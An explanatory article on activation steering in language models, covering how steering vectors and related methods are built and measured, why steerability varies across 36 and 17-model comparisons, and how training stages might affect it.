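# How a Model's Training History Affects Whether It Can Be Steered at Inference Time

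## What does it mean to steer a model at inference time?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. Steering a model at inference time means changing its behaviour while it runs by intervening in its computation, without changing its weights. Researchers have used such interventions to make models more or less flattering, or more likely to refuse requests, without training a new model for each purpose.

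An intervention that steers one model cleanly may barely affect a second and make a third incoherent. Training is an obvious place to look for the reason, because the models learned different things at different times, but they usually differ in architecture and vocabulary too.

### From tokens to probabilities

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In Llama 2 7B, a model with about seven billion weights, that vector has 4,096 numbers. It is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the standard reference for this description of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

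Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the stream, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses in one line:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, the vector of numbers the network has computed for a given token at that layer. Each layer only adds to this vector, so intervening from outside is easy. If a researcher adds another vector after layer 16, every later layer processes the sum exactly as if the earlier layers had produced it.

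After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a large matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter (*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, 2025). If "yes" has a logit two higher than "no", it is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Any steering method has to change the differences between logits.

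### The stages of training

Most developers publish only the finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 family, including the training data and many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training sequence in usable detail.

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining continues the same task on 100 billion tokens of more selective data, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, extends the length of text the model can handle. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been specifically trained to act as an assistant.

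Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Olmo 3 uses a form of this called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward, which for Olmo 3 comes largely from automatic checks of correctness. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

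Base models and assistants are less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare for the later stages. Comparing a base model with its assistant version therefore means comparing a model that has had some exposure to instructions with one that has had much more.

### Three places to intervene

A steering vector changes a model's activations. Guided decoding changes the next-token scores during generation, using a second signal such as the scores of another model or of an earlier layer. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) takes the difference between the model's predictions with and without a condition, such as a prompt, multiplies it by a guidance scale γ, and adds the result to the unconditional prediction. At γ = 1 this gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and values above 1 exaggerate the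 condition's effect.

### Building and adding a steering vector

In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) recounts that he and his colleagues coined the term "steering vector" in 2022 for a vector that makes a frozen model reproduce one particular sentence. They found each vector by optimisation. They then averaged the vectors for positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for negative ones, and found that adding a multiple of the difference could flip a sentence's sentiment. Today a steering vector usually represents a trait or concept, and researchers compute it directly from activations.

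Researchers start with a set of contrastive pairs. The two inputs in each pair differ in the target behaviour and, ideally, in nothing else. In contrastive activation addition, the best-known method, both inputs contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the opposite letter. The researcher runs both inputs through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one set from the other. Each result reflects the target behaviour but also many incidental differences, including the difference between the letters A and B. Averaging over hundreds of pairs cancels the incidental differences, provided that they vary from pair to pair.

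The average also has a mathematical justification. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, look for the single vector v that, when added to every negative activation h₋, minimises the mean squared distance to its positive partner h₊, E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². This vector is the mean of the differences, because the mean of any set of points minimises the mean squared distance to them. Two other methods use the direction in which the differences vary most, or the weights of a classifier that separates positive from negative examples. On questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in a Llama 7B chat model, steering with the mean of differences gave the target answer an average probability of 86%, against 79% for the classifier and 64% for the direction of greatest variance. The theorem covers only distances between activations at one layer,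 so it does not guarantee that later layers will respond to the shift as intended.

A fuller version of the procedure appears in work by Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, who needed one that would run on half-trained models. To extract a vector for "evil", they wrote descriptions of a malicious character named Alex and matching descriptions of a kind one. They combined each with situations such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and had the model continue the text. A second language model judged each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence, and the team kept only those that passed 50 on both. They averaged the activations over the generated tokens at one layer, separately for the two characters, and subtracted one mean from the other to get v. During later generation they added it to the residual stream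 at that same layer, for every token of the response:

h ← h + c·μ·v/‖v‖

The fraction v/‖v‖ is the steering vector scaled to length one, so it gives only a direction. The factor μ is the average length of an activation at that layer in the model being steered. The researcher chooses the coefficient c, which sets the size of the push as a fraction of that average length. Most of the Olmo 3 experiments on base checkpoints used c = 0.5 at layer 16.

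Suppose that activations at the chosen layer have a typical length of 40 in one model and 200 in another. A researcher who adds a vector of length 20 to both has moved the first by half its usual length and the second by a tenth. If only the first changes its behaviour, the result reflects the length of their activations rather than how steerable the models are. Activation lengths commonly vary with depth and between model families. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that one fixed strength can therefore be "a negligible edit at one injection site and an overwhelming one at another". Activation lengths also vary during a single training run, most of all early on, which is why Moskvoretskii and colleagues added μ to the formula they took from earlier work.

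*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), an audit of 17 models, shows how much measuring steering strength in the wrong unit can mislead. With unscaled vectors at a fixed layer and coefficient, larger models in the Qwen3 series looked steadily more steerable. But the unscaled vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no orderly relation to model size. Once the team scaled the vectors and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength, no significant trend remained. Correcting the outcome measure or the choice of layer and strength also removed the trend, so the units were only part of the problem.

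Dividing by ‖v‖ gives all steering vectors the same length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that individual activation differences have similar lengths across datasets, but the steering vectors averaged from them vary widely in length, because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel. A short v is therefore a sign that the pairs disagreed, and the division removes that information.

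The same c can still have different effects in different models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose new coefficients when they moved from base models to assistants. For impoliteness in Apertus-8B, a second open model, they raised c from 0.15 to 0.7. Scaling by μ removes one known distortion from comparisons between training stages, but retuning c gives the experimenter some freedom again.

### How to tell whether it worked

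The simplest score is the change in trait expression. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had the model continue 20 neutral prompts ten times each, with and without the vector, and subtracted the judge's average trait score for the unsteered text from its average for the steered text. Random vectors of the same length, and vectors built from pairs with shuffled labels, produced changes near zero, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on adding a vector of that size. On the final Olmo 3 base model, the evil vector raised the average score by 11 points from a baseline of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 26 between answers. With such a low baseline, that wide a spread means that a minority of answers changed a lot and most hardly changed. Human raters agreed with the judge 91% of the time on easy cases, where one text in a pair had scored below 20 and the other above 70.

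Incoherent text can also get a high trait score. One steered continuation in the same study scored 91 for evil but only 19 for coherence. A sentence about how Alex would advise influencing people turned into "Kill them" and then into an unrelated story about a shooting. Strong steering also made the text incoherent in Subramani's early examples, where "the taste is excellent!" stayed the same under a weak push but became "taste is bitter taste is bitter" under a strong one.

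The usual remedy is to score quality alongside the concept. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues had a judge model give each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. They combined the scores using the harmonic mean, which is close to zero whenever any one score is. To see why the choice of score matters, suppose the target concept is the sea and the instruction is to explain how to boil an egg.

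| Invented response | Trait score (0–100) | Change from baseline | Concept / instruction / fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered: "Simmer it for eight minutes." | 0 | – | 0 / 2 / 2 | 0 |
| Moderate push: "Simmer it for eight minutes in water as salty as the sea." | 45 | +45 | 1 / 2 / 2 | 1.5 |
| Strong push: "Sea waves the sea salt sea sea." | 95 | +95 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 0 |

The strong push changes trait expression more than twice as much as the moderate one, but its harmonic mean is zero, the same as with no push. A score of zero therefore doesn't show whether a model ignored the steering vector or broke down under it. These are different problems, and training could cause either.

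In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed the two quantities separately by plotting concept score against the harmonic mean of fluency and instruction-following, at a dozen steering strengths per method. They compared a model they had trained from the start with a separate control input to a Pythia model steered by difference of means. The steered Pythia model came close to their model's concept scores only at strengths where the quality of its text had collapsed.

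Another option is to fix the acceptable damage in advance. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the settings that most changed seven behaviours in four chat models while keeping the loss of accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning within a limit. He then froze each setting and tried it on fresh data. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With three points, 72.7% did. A model's steerability, meaning how far an intervention moves the intended behaviour while the output stays coherent, therefore depends on how much damage is tolerated. It also depends on the strength at which it is measured. In the audit by Wu, Zhao and Chen, the effect of a vector rose with c, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell as the output degraded. Measuring two checkpoints at the same c can therefore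 test one at its peak and the other past it.

### What training would have to explain

The question is which of the properties that control relies on are set by training, and at which stage. A steering vector relies on at least three. The trait has to correspond to roughly the same direction in many contexts, or the average will not represent it. The later layers have to turn movement along that direction into the right change in the logits. The model also has to tolerate a push large enough to have an effect. Guided decoding needs a second signal that differs from the model's own scores in a useful way, and CFG needs a sensible prediction when the condition is missing. Pretraining might set some of these properties permanently, while midtraining or post-training creates, strengthens or damages others.

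Comparisons between finished models are weak evidence of how training affects steering, since such models rarely differ in only one respect. Even the different sizes of Qwen3 come from separate training runs, as Wu, Zhao and Chen note about their own trend line. Checkpoints from a single run share an architecture and show when a property appears, but not which part of the data or procedure produced it. Finding that out requires training two models that differ in one ingredient, which is expensive. Castillo and colleagues made their closely matched comparison at about 400 million parameters, and at three billion they relied on a Pythia model that another group had pretrained.

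## How much does steering vary between models, and is the model the cause?

Researchers introduced most steering methods with results from only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 open models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Many of the models barely responded, and some got worse. One method, DoLa, is a form of guided decoding. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, change activations but are built differently from the contrastive steering vectors described so far.

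### Turning examples into a vector

A language model can often work out a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After "hot → cold, big → small, tall →" it will usually continue with "short", although the prompt never mentions antonyms. By the last arrow, the model's activations must contain something that distinguishes "give the opposite" from "translate into French". Function vectors and task vectors are attempts to capture that information and insert it into the model's activations when the prompt has no examples.

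To make a task vector, a researcher runs a prompt with five examples and records the whole activation at one layer, at the end of the prompt. The researcher then runs a new prompt that contains only the query word and, at the same layer, overwrites the model's own activation with the recorded one:

h ← v_task

A function vector leaves the model's activation in place and adds to it. Each attention layer has many heads, which work in parallel and contribute separate outputs to the residual stream. The method assumes that a few heads carry the task. To find them, the researcher first averages every head's output over prompts with ten correct examples. The researcher then runs prompts whose examples pair words at random and so give no clue to the task, replaces one head's output with its average from the good prompts, and measures how far the right answer recovers. The function vector is the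 sum of the averages ā for the n heads that help most, and λ sets its strength:

h ← h + λ·(ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₙ)

Neither method subtracts a negative example from a positive one, and both concern tasks with right answers rather than traits such as flattery. So the results may not carry over to trait steering, although trait steering, too, depends heavily on the choice of layer and strength.

### The 36-model comparison

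Da Silva and colleagues used eleven tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and four European languages in both directions. They divided each model's accuracy with the vector and no examples by its accuracy with five ordinary examples, so a model's poor Italian doesn't count as a failure of steering. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that reached each fraction of five-shot accuracy.

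| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Every row uses the best layer for each combination. The default function vectors had strength λ = 1 and used 2 or 16 heads in smaller models and 2 or 64 in larger ones. The search tried up to 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64. The task-vector row leaves out the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families, which the team could not run because of software changes.

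The search included the default settings, so any combination that passed with the defaults also passed after the search. At the 90% mark, the defaults failed in 80% of combinations. In 32% of all combinations, the defaults failed but another setting passed, so the model could be steered and the default strength or number of heads was wrong. In the remaining 48%, no setting reached the mark, and in 24% none reached even half of five-shot accuracy.

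Default settings can make comparisons between models misleading. On the capital-cities task, GPT-J, a 2021 model used extensively in earlier research on function vectors, came close to its best result with just two of its 448 heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, which has 1,024 heads, the vector had little effect until it included 128 of them, and it kept improving up to 512. With the default two or 16 heads, Mistral would have looked unsteerable on this task. The default strength, λ = 1, can mislead too. A vector summed over a few heads can be small compared with the residual stream, so the same λ produces a different proportional change in each model.

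The search also makes steering look better than it is. For a 32-layer model, it tries 2,048 combinations of layer, strength and head count and keeps the best score on only 50 test pairs per task, so some settings will pass partly by luck. Da Silva and colleagues call their count optimistic. Choosing the settings on one set of words and testing them on another, as Raj did for behaviours, would probably have given a figure below 52%. The gap between 20% and 52% is therefore an upper estimate of how much the default settings lowered the result.

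The team patched only one layer at a time, so a failed search doesn't prove that a model is unsteerable. Even when steering succeeds, the vector may not have carried the task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested function vectors against other directions of equal length in two models. In Llama, the correct vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four comparison directions ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. The two models differed in how specific the effect was. The researchers then kept the task but changed which labels stood for which answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed tied to the old ones, so some of what a function vector adds is a push towards particular words.

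### What remains after better settings

Wu and colleagues also encountered the settings problem in their audit of 17 models, which used vectors for concepts such as Paris or a piano. They counted a concept as a pass if its vector favoured the right words over those for a control concept, the control's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither. With a fixed layer two-thirds of the way through the network, the pass rates of five Qwen3 models were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, in order of size. When the team chose the layer and strength using a separate set of concepts, the rates were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. The two rounds used different procedures, so each model's two rates are not strictly comparable, but most of the erratic variation between models disappeared. Every model did best at a layer about 80% of the way through, so the original layer was too early for all of them.

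Model families still differed after careful tuning. The same audit measured how far each vector raised the log-probability of its target words relative to the control words. Among models of eight or nine billion parameters, the average effect varied threefold, from 7.0 in Ministral 8B to 11.0 in Llama 3.1 8B, 13.2 in Qwen3 8B and 21.0 in Gemma 2 9B. But Ministral passed on 96% of concepts, the same share as Gemma. Log-probabilities also depend on how a model's vocabulary splits words and on how confident its predictions are before steering. A ranking of models by steerability can therefore change with the measure, even when the settings are good.

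### Is it the dataset instead?

A year before the 36-model comparison, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of these sets came from a collection that a language model wrote to probe personality, beliefs and attitudes relevant to AI safety. Their two main models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, differ in size, architecture and training data.

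For each question, the researchers took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They repeated this with the steering vector multiplied by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the averages. The slope of the line is their measure of steerability. A slope of 2 means adding one more unit of the vector raises the target answer's lead by two logits. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

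The datasets that steered well in Llama tended to steer well in Qwen too. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77 on ordinary prompts and 0.59 when the researchers added instructions that were absent during vector extraction. They repeated the layer search for the worst datasets and found the same best layer in almost every case, so the choice of layer does not explain the poor results. Steerability was also highly correlated between every pair of models when they added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B.

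Steerability also varied a great deal around the average within each dataset. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Some of this variation came from the answer format. Steering worked better when the target answer was B on questions about corrigibility towards neutral goals, but when it was A on questions about whether the model knows it is a language model. Many datasets also steered more readily towards "Yes" than "No". Tan and colleagues had randomised the letters and the yes/no answers, which can keep a preference for A out of the vector but doesn't make the model equally easy to move towards A and B. The slope measured for a trait can therefore partly reflect how easily the model is steered towards a particular letter.

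These results are good evidence that the dataset matters, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't. A rank correlation only compares order. If every slope in Qwen were half the corresponding slope in Llama, the correlation would be 1, even though Llama would be twice as steerable. Even for order, a correlation of 0.77 means that the two rankings share about 59% of their variance, and 0.59 means about a third. Noise accounts for some of the rest, but real differences between the models could too, and the study did find differences. Steerability on ordinary prompts predicted steerability on altered prompts better in Llama (0.89) than in Qwen (0.69). The amount of variation between questions in a dataset correlated at only 0.47 across the two models, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that models may differ in how much they mix irrelevant features into a concept.

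Agreement between models could itself be a result of training, because most language models learn from heavily overlapping web text. If a concept is common and consistent in that text, every model may learn it in a form that steers well, and the dataset will look like the cause. Billa (2026) starts from this expectation in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. For 24 simple concepts, he measured how often applying a model's output matrix to an intermediate layer already gives the right answer. That measure in Gemma 2 2B predicted how well the concepts would steer in Qwen 7B (correlation 0.85) and Llama 8B (0.88), almost as well as each model's own measurements did. Steering worked well for the continent a place belongs to but hardly at all for whether a number is odd or even. These results support the agreement Tan and colleagues found, but they don't show whether the concept itself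 or the text that all the models learned from makes steering easy.

The task also mattered in the 36-model comparison, where many models steered poorly on translation out of English. But neither the model nor the dataset alone predicts the outcome. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran contrastive activation addition on several models, using steering strengths they had chosen in advance on separate data. The table shows the share of questions on which each model gave the target answer before and after steering.

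| Model | Hallucination questions | Refusal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 58% → 84% | 66% → 78% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 58% → 58% | 68% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% → 56% | 74% → 82% |
| Gemma 7B | 72% → 88% | 32% → 54% |

All four models moved by at least eight points on refusal, but on hallucination two moved a lot and two hardly moved. Another method, inference-time intervention, did move the 13B Llama on the same hallucination questions, from 58% to 70%. All the scores are multiples of two points, which suggests about 50 questions per test, so the smallest differences amount to a few answers. The smaller Llama's 26-point gain and the larger one's zero gain are harder to attribute to noise.

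### Size and architecture

Da Silva and colleagues compared their models on number of layers, number of attention heads, width, vocabulary size, type of attention, activation function and context length (the amount of text a model can handle at once). They found no pattern linking any of these to poor steering. Only Gemma 2 9B stood out, because its early layers already gave almost all the probability to a single token. The researchers connect this with distillation, a training method in which a model learns to match another model's predictions, rather than with architecture. A modest effect of architecture would not show up in this comparison, because the models also differed in many other ways.

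Studies of model size contradict one another. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models towards and away from refusal. The peak effect shrank with size, and they fitted it with

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest, so nearly all the decline falls between 7B and 13B. It is also a curve with three adjustable numbers fitted to three models, which makes a close fit uninformative. They suggest that a larger model does more computation after the intervention and drowns it out, but they did not test this.

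Steering the larger model at too low a strength would produce the same decline. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) plotted the effect of steering against its strength for Llama models of 8B and 70B. The 70B curve looked like the 8B curve stretched sideways, with the same peak at a higher strength, and the 70B model's text degraded less at high strengths. If both models were tested at the same low strength, the 70B model would seem harder to steer. Ali and colleagues did not rescale their vectors to the length of each model's activations, so this could explain their result.

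*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports the opposite trend. It covers hundreds of concepts and concludes that newer, larger models are more steerable. However, a model's age and size are separate properties, and newer models are usually also trained on more data and post-trained differently.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) also found that the larger of two Gemma 2 models was easier to steer. The researchers steered both models along directions related to refusal, which they took from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. At layer 20, 12 of 100 features in the 2B model failed to reach the target effect at any strength tried, compared with 2 of 75 in the 9B model. But layer 20 is late in the 2B model, which has 26 layers, and near the middle of the 9B model, which has 42. Steering two layers later in the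 2B model raised its failure rate from 12% to 27%, so depth could account for much of the difference between the models. Google also trained the 9B model on about four times as many tokens as the 2B model.

The Pythia models allow a cleaner test of size because their developers trained every size on the same data in the same order. Billa could steer 5 of 23 concepts in the 160-million-parameter model and 9 of 23 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with no gain after 2.8 billion. The average change in the target word's probability rose from 0.011 to 0.037. Very small models seem to lack some concepts in a usable form. Billa tested only single-word answers, so the plateau may not hold for more complicated behaviours.

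In the Qwen3 series, Wu and colleagues estimated that each doubling of size added 0.31 to the steering effect, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which is compatible with a small decline, no change or a moderate rise. They estimate that ruling out a rise of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models. Steering still worked in larger models, with an effect clearly above zero in all five models from 24 to 72 billion parameters.

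How well steering works may depend more on what is being changed than on model size alone. A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes an informal test in which a vector for "owl" was supposed to make Gemma 3 models misidentify the caracara, which is a falcon. Smaller models gave the wrong answer, while larger ones became incoherent before they did. Its author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. The test used only a handful of questions and one simple method, so it cannot establish that explanation, but overriding a known fact may well get harder as models get larger, even if changing tone or topic does not.

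### Moving a vector from one model to another

If separately trained models store a concept in similar ways, a steering vector from one should work in another, but usually not as a direct copy, because the individual numbers in an activation have no common meaning across models. Models trained from different random weights can represent the same concept along different directions, and models often differ in how many numbers an activation contains.

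Researchers therefore first learn a translation. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call external tools, the researchers gave a smaller model S and its larger sibling R the same harmless inputs and recorded both sets of activations. They then fitted a matrix W and a constant b so that

A_R(x) ≈ W·A_S(x) + b

for each input x. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the constant cancels and W alone translates it: v_R ≈ W·v_S. To keep the fit manageable, they first reduced each model's activations to the few directions in which they vary most. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a similar compressed mapping to carry capabilities between models of different widths.

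Translating vectors between models with a flexible matrix can work even if the models arrange concepts differently, because the matrix can stretch one space to fit the other. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve the angles between concepts. On a measure of how faithfully the output expressed the concept, vectors translated this way scored an average of 5.6 points lower than vectors built in the steered model itself. This small loss suggests that both models arrange concepts similarly.

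Steering vectors for some concepts transfer between models better than others. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), researchers transferred vectors that make a model answer in a given language. They divided each vector's success by that of a vector built in the receiving model, to account for some languages being harder to steer. Vectors for some languages transferred well and others did not, and those for more frequent languages tended to do better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Plentiful training text may lead different models to similar representations, which would explain the link with frequency, but the correlation alone does not establish the cause.

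Many of the reported successes in transferring steering vectors between models involve closely related models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models, translating them using the models' output matrices. It also transferred vectors between GPT-2 models of different sizes. Meta made the small Llama models by pruning and distilling larger ones, which partly explains their similarity to the 8B model. Transfer between unrelated families is stronger evidence of common structure, but those families were still trained on much of the same web text.

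A successful transfer also shows only that a vector's direction works in the receiving model. It is little evidence of how strongly the vector must be applied to steer that model, or how strongly it can be applied before the model's text becomes incoherent. Two models could therefore share a concept's direction almost perfectly and still differ widely in steerability.

### Why released models cannot isolate training history

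The models in the 36-model comparison differ in almost everything at once, as five of similar size show:

| Model | Training tokens | Second pretraining stage | Vocabulary | Heads share keys and values | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | No | 50,432 | No | 2,048 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | No | 32,000 | No | 4,096 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 trillion | Yes | 100,352 | No | 4,096 |
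| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 15 trillion | Yes | 128,256 | Yes | 131,072 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 trillion | Yes | 152,064 | Yes | 131,072 |

The fifth column records whether groups of attention heads share some of their intermediate calculations, which saves memory. Suppose steering worked well in the first two models and badly in the last two. The cause could be the number of tokens, the extra pretraining stage, the larger vocabulary, the shared calculations, the longer context, or the content of the data, which most developers do not publish. Adding more models from the same families helps less than it seems to. Models in a family share most of their design and training, so for many purposes 36 models from 14 families are closer to 14 observations than to 36.

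The 36 models also differ in post-training, since they include both base models and assistants. On average, post-training was associated with better results for function vectors and worse results for task vectors. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, the Qwen models were base models and the Llama models were assistants, so any comparison between those families is also a comparison between training stages.

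A few pairs of models come closer to a controlled test. Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B have the same number of layers and heads, the same width and the same vocabulary size, yet DoLa clearly improved Llama 1's score on a test of truthfulness and barely changed Llama 2's. Architecture is unlikely to explain that gap. Training is a more likely cause, but Meta changed both the data and the number of tokens between the two models and doubled the context length, so this comparison can't show which change mattered.

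Da Silva and colleagues offer hypotheses but write that limited resources kept them from making a conclusive case for any. One is that a second pretraining stage, with its much lower learning rate (smaller updates to the weights), causes a model's answer to emerge only in its late layers, which would undermine DoLa's comparison between layers. They checked this on OLMo, for which they had checkpoints, and found no significant difference between the end of the first stage and the end of the second. Answers were already emerging late after 100 billion tokens. They do not consider the hypothesis refuted, since they could test only one model.

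Da Silva and colleagues also suggest that the number of training tokens and the quality and style of the data affect steering, but they explicitly label this speculation. Developers now train small models on far more text than older rules of thumb recommended, and the researchers think it conceivable that this changes how interpretable a model's internal workings are. They ran no experiments on this for function vectors or task vectors.

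## What must a model's activations look like for a steering vector to work?

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of training. A more direct approach is to find out which properties of the activations a steering vector depends on, and then whether training produces them. Researchers have mainly studied whether the activation differences from different contrastive pairs point the same way, and whether positive and negative activations are well separated along the resulting direction.

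### Do the differences point the same way?

Let Δᵢ be the activation difference of pair i, and v the average of all n differences, which is the steering vector. Directional agreement is the average cosine between v and the individual differences:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ (Δᵢ·v) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

Two vectors have a cosine of 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but a made-up example with two numbers is enough to show what can go wrong.

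| Behaviour | Differences | Steering vector | Length | Cosine with each difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (2, 0), (1.8, 0.6), (1.9, −0.5) | (1.9, 0.03) | 1.9 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.96 |
| Inconsistent | (2, 0), (−1, 1.7), (0.2, −2) | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.41 | 0.97, −0.70, 0.34 |

All six differences have a length of about 2. For the consistent behaviour, the steering vector is close to the shift that each pair needs. For the inconsistent behaviour, the differences mostly cancel out. An example that needs a shift of (−1, 1.7) gets (0.4, −0.1), which pushes it the wrong way. Increasing the strength makes this worse, because a vector five times as long pushes the example five times as far in the wrong direction.

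The amount of cancellation also measures agreement. If all the differences have the same length L, agreement equals ‖v‖/L, because the average of Δᵢ·v is v·v. On average, the individual differences are 1.03 times as long as the steering vector for the consistent behaviour and 4.8 times as long for the inconsistent one.

### Are the two groups well apart?

To measure separation, researchers draw a line through the mean of the positive activations and the mean of the negative ones, and project every activation onto it. Each activation becomes a single number, its position on the line. The discriminability index d′ is the distance between the group means divided by the typical spread within a group:

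d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the two groups' mean positions, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. If both groups are bell-shaped and equally wide, a d′ of 4 leaves about 2% of each group on the wrong side of the midpoint, and a d′ of 1 leaves about 31%.

High agreement doesn't guarantee good separation. Suppose three negative activations lie at 0, 5 and 10 on the line and their positive partners at 2, 7 and 12. Every difference is 2, so agreement is perfect, yet the groups overlap almost completely and d′ is only about 0.5. Adding 2 would still turn each negative activation into its partner. But if the later layers respond only when an activation passes a threshold, say 6, a shift from 0 to 2 will have no effect.

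### Thirty-six behaviours in one model

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested both measures on Llama 2 7B Chat in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). They used 36 multiple-choice datasets from the collection that Tan and colleagues had used. For each dataset, they built a vector from 250 pairs at layer 13, added it on 500 other questions, and measured how much the target answer's lead over the other answer changed.

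The vectors backfired, reducing that lead, on about a third of all questions. The rate ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer backfires, as did those with a higher d′.

The link between agreement and average effect is partly automatic, because the team added each vector at its natural length, which gave inconsistent behaviours a weaker push. In Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the steering vector was about half as long as the individual differences in the most steerable datasets and less than a quarter as long in the least steerable. By the formula above, that corresponds to agreement of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25. The backfires are better evidence for the link, because shortening a vector makes its effect smaller but, at least for modest pushes, shouldn't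 reverse it.

More data does not seem to make difficult behaviours easier to steer. The thesis compared vectors built from small random subsets with a vector built from 500 pairs. In most datasets, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.9, and 150 for one above 0.95. Vectors for the more steerable datasets converged with fewer pairs, as expected if the activation differences within those pairs point in similar directions. But the vectors for difficult behaviours also converged, on directions that were wrong for many of the questions.

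Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether the prompt already contained the answer, gave an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or included five worked examples. Every type had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between prompt types as low as 0.07, yet the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer whatever the prompt type. Braun's thesis concludes that this depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour rather than on the prompts' wording.

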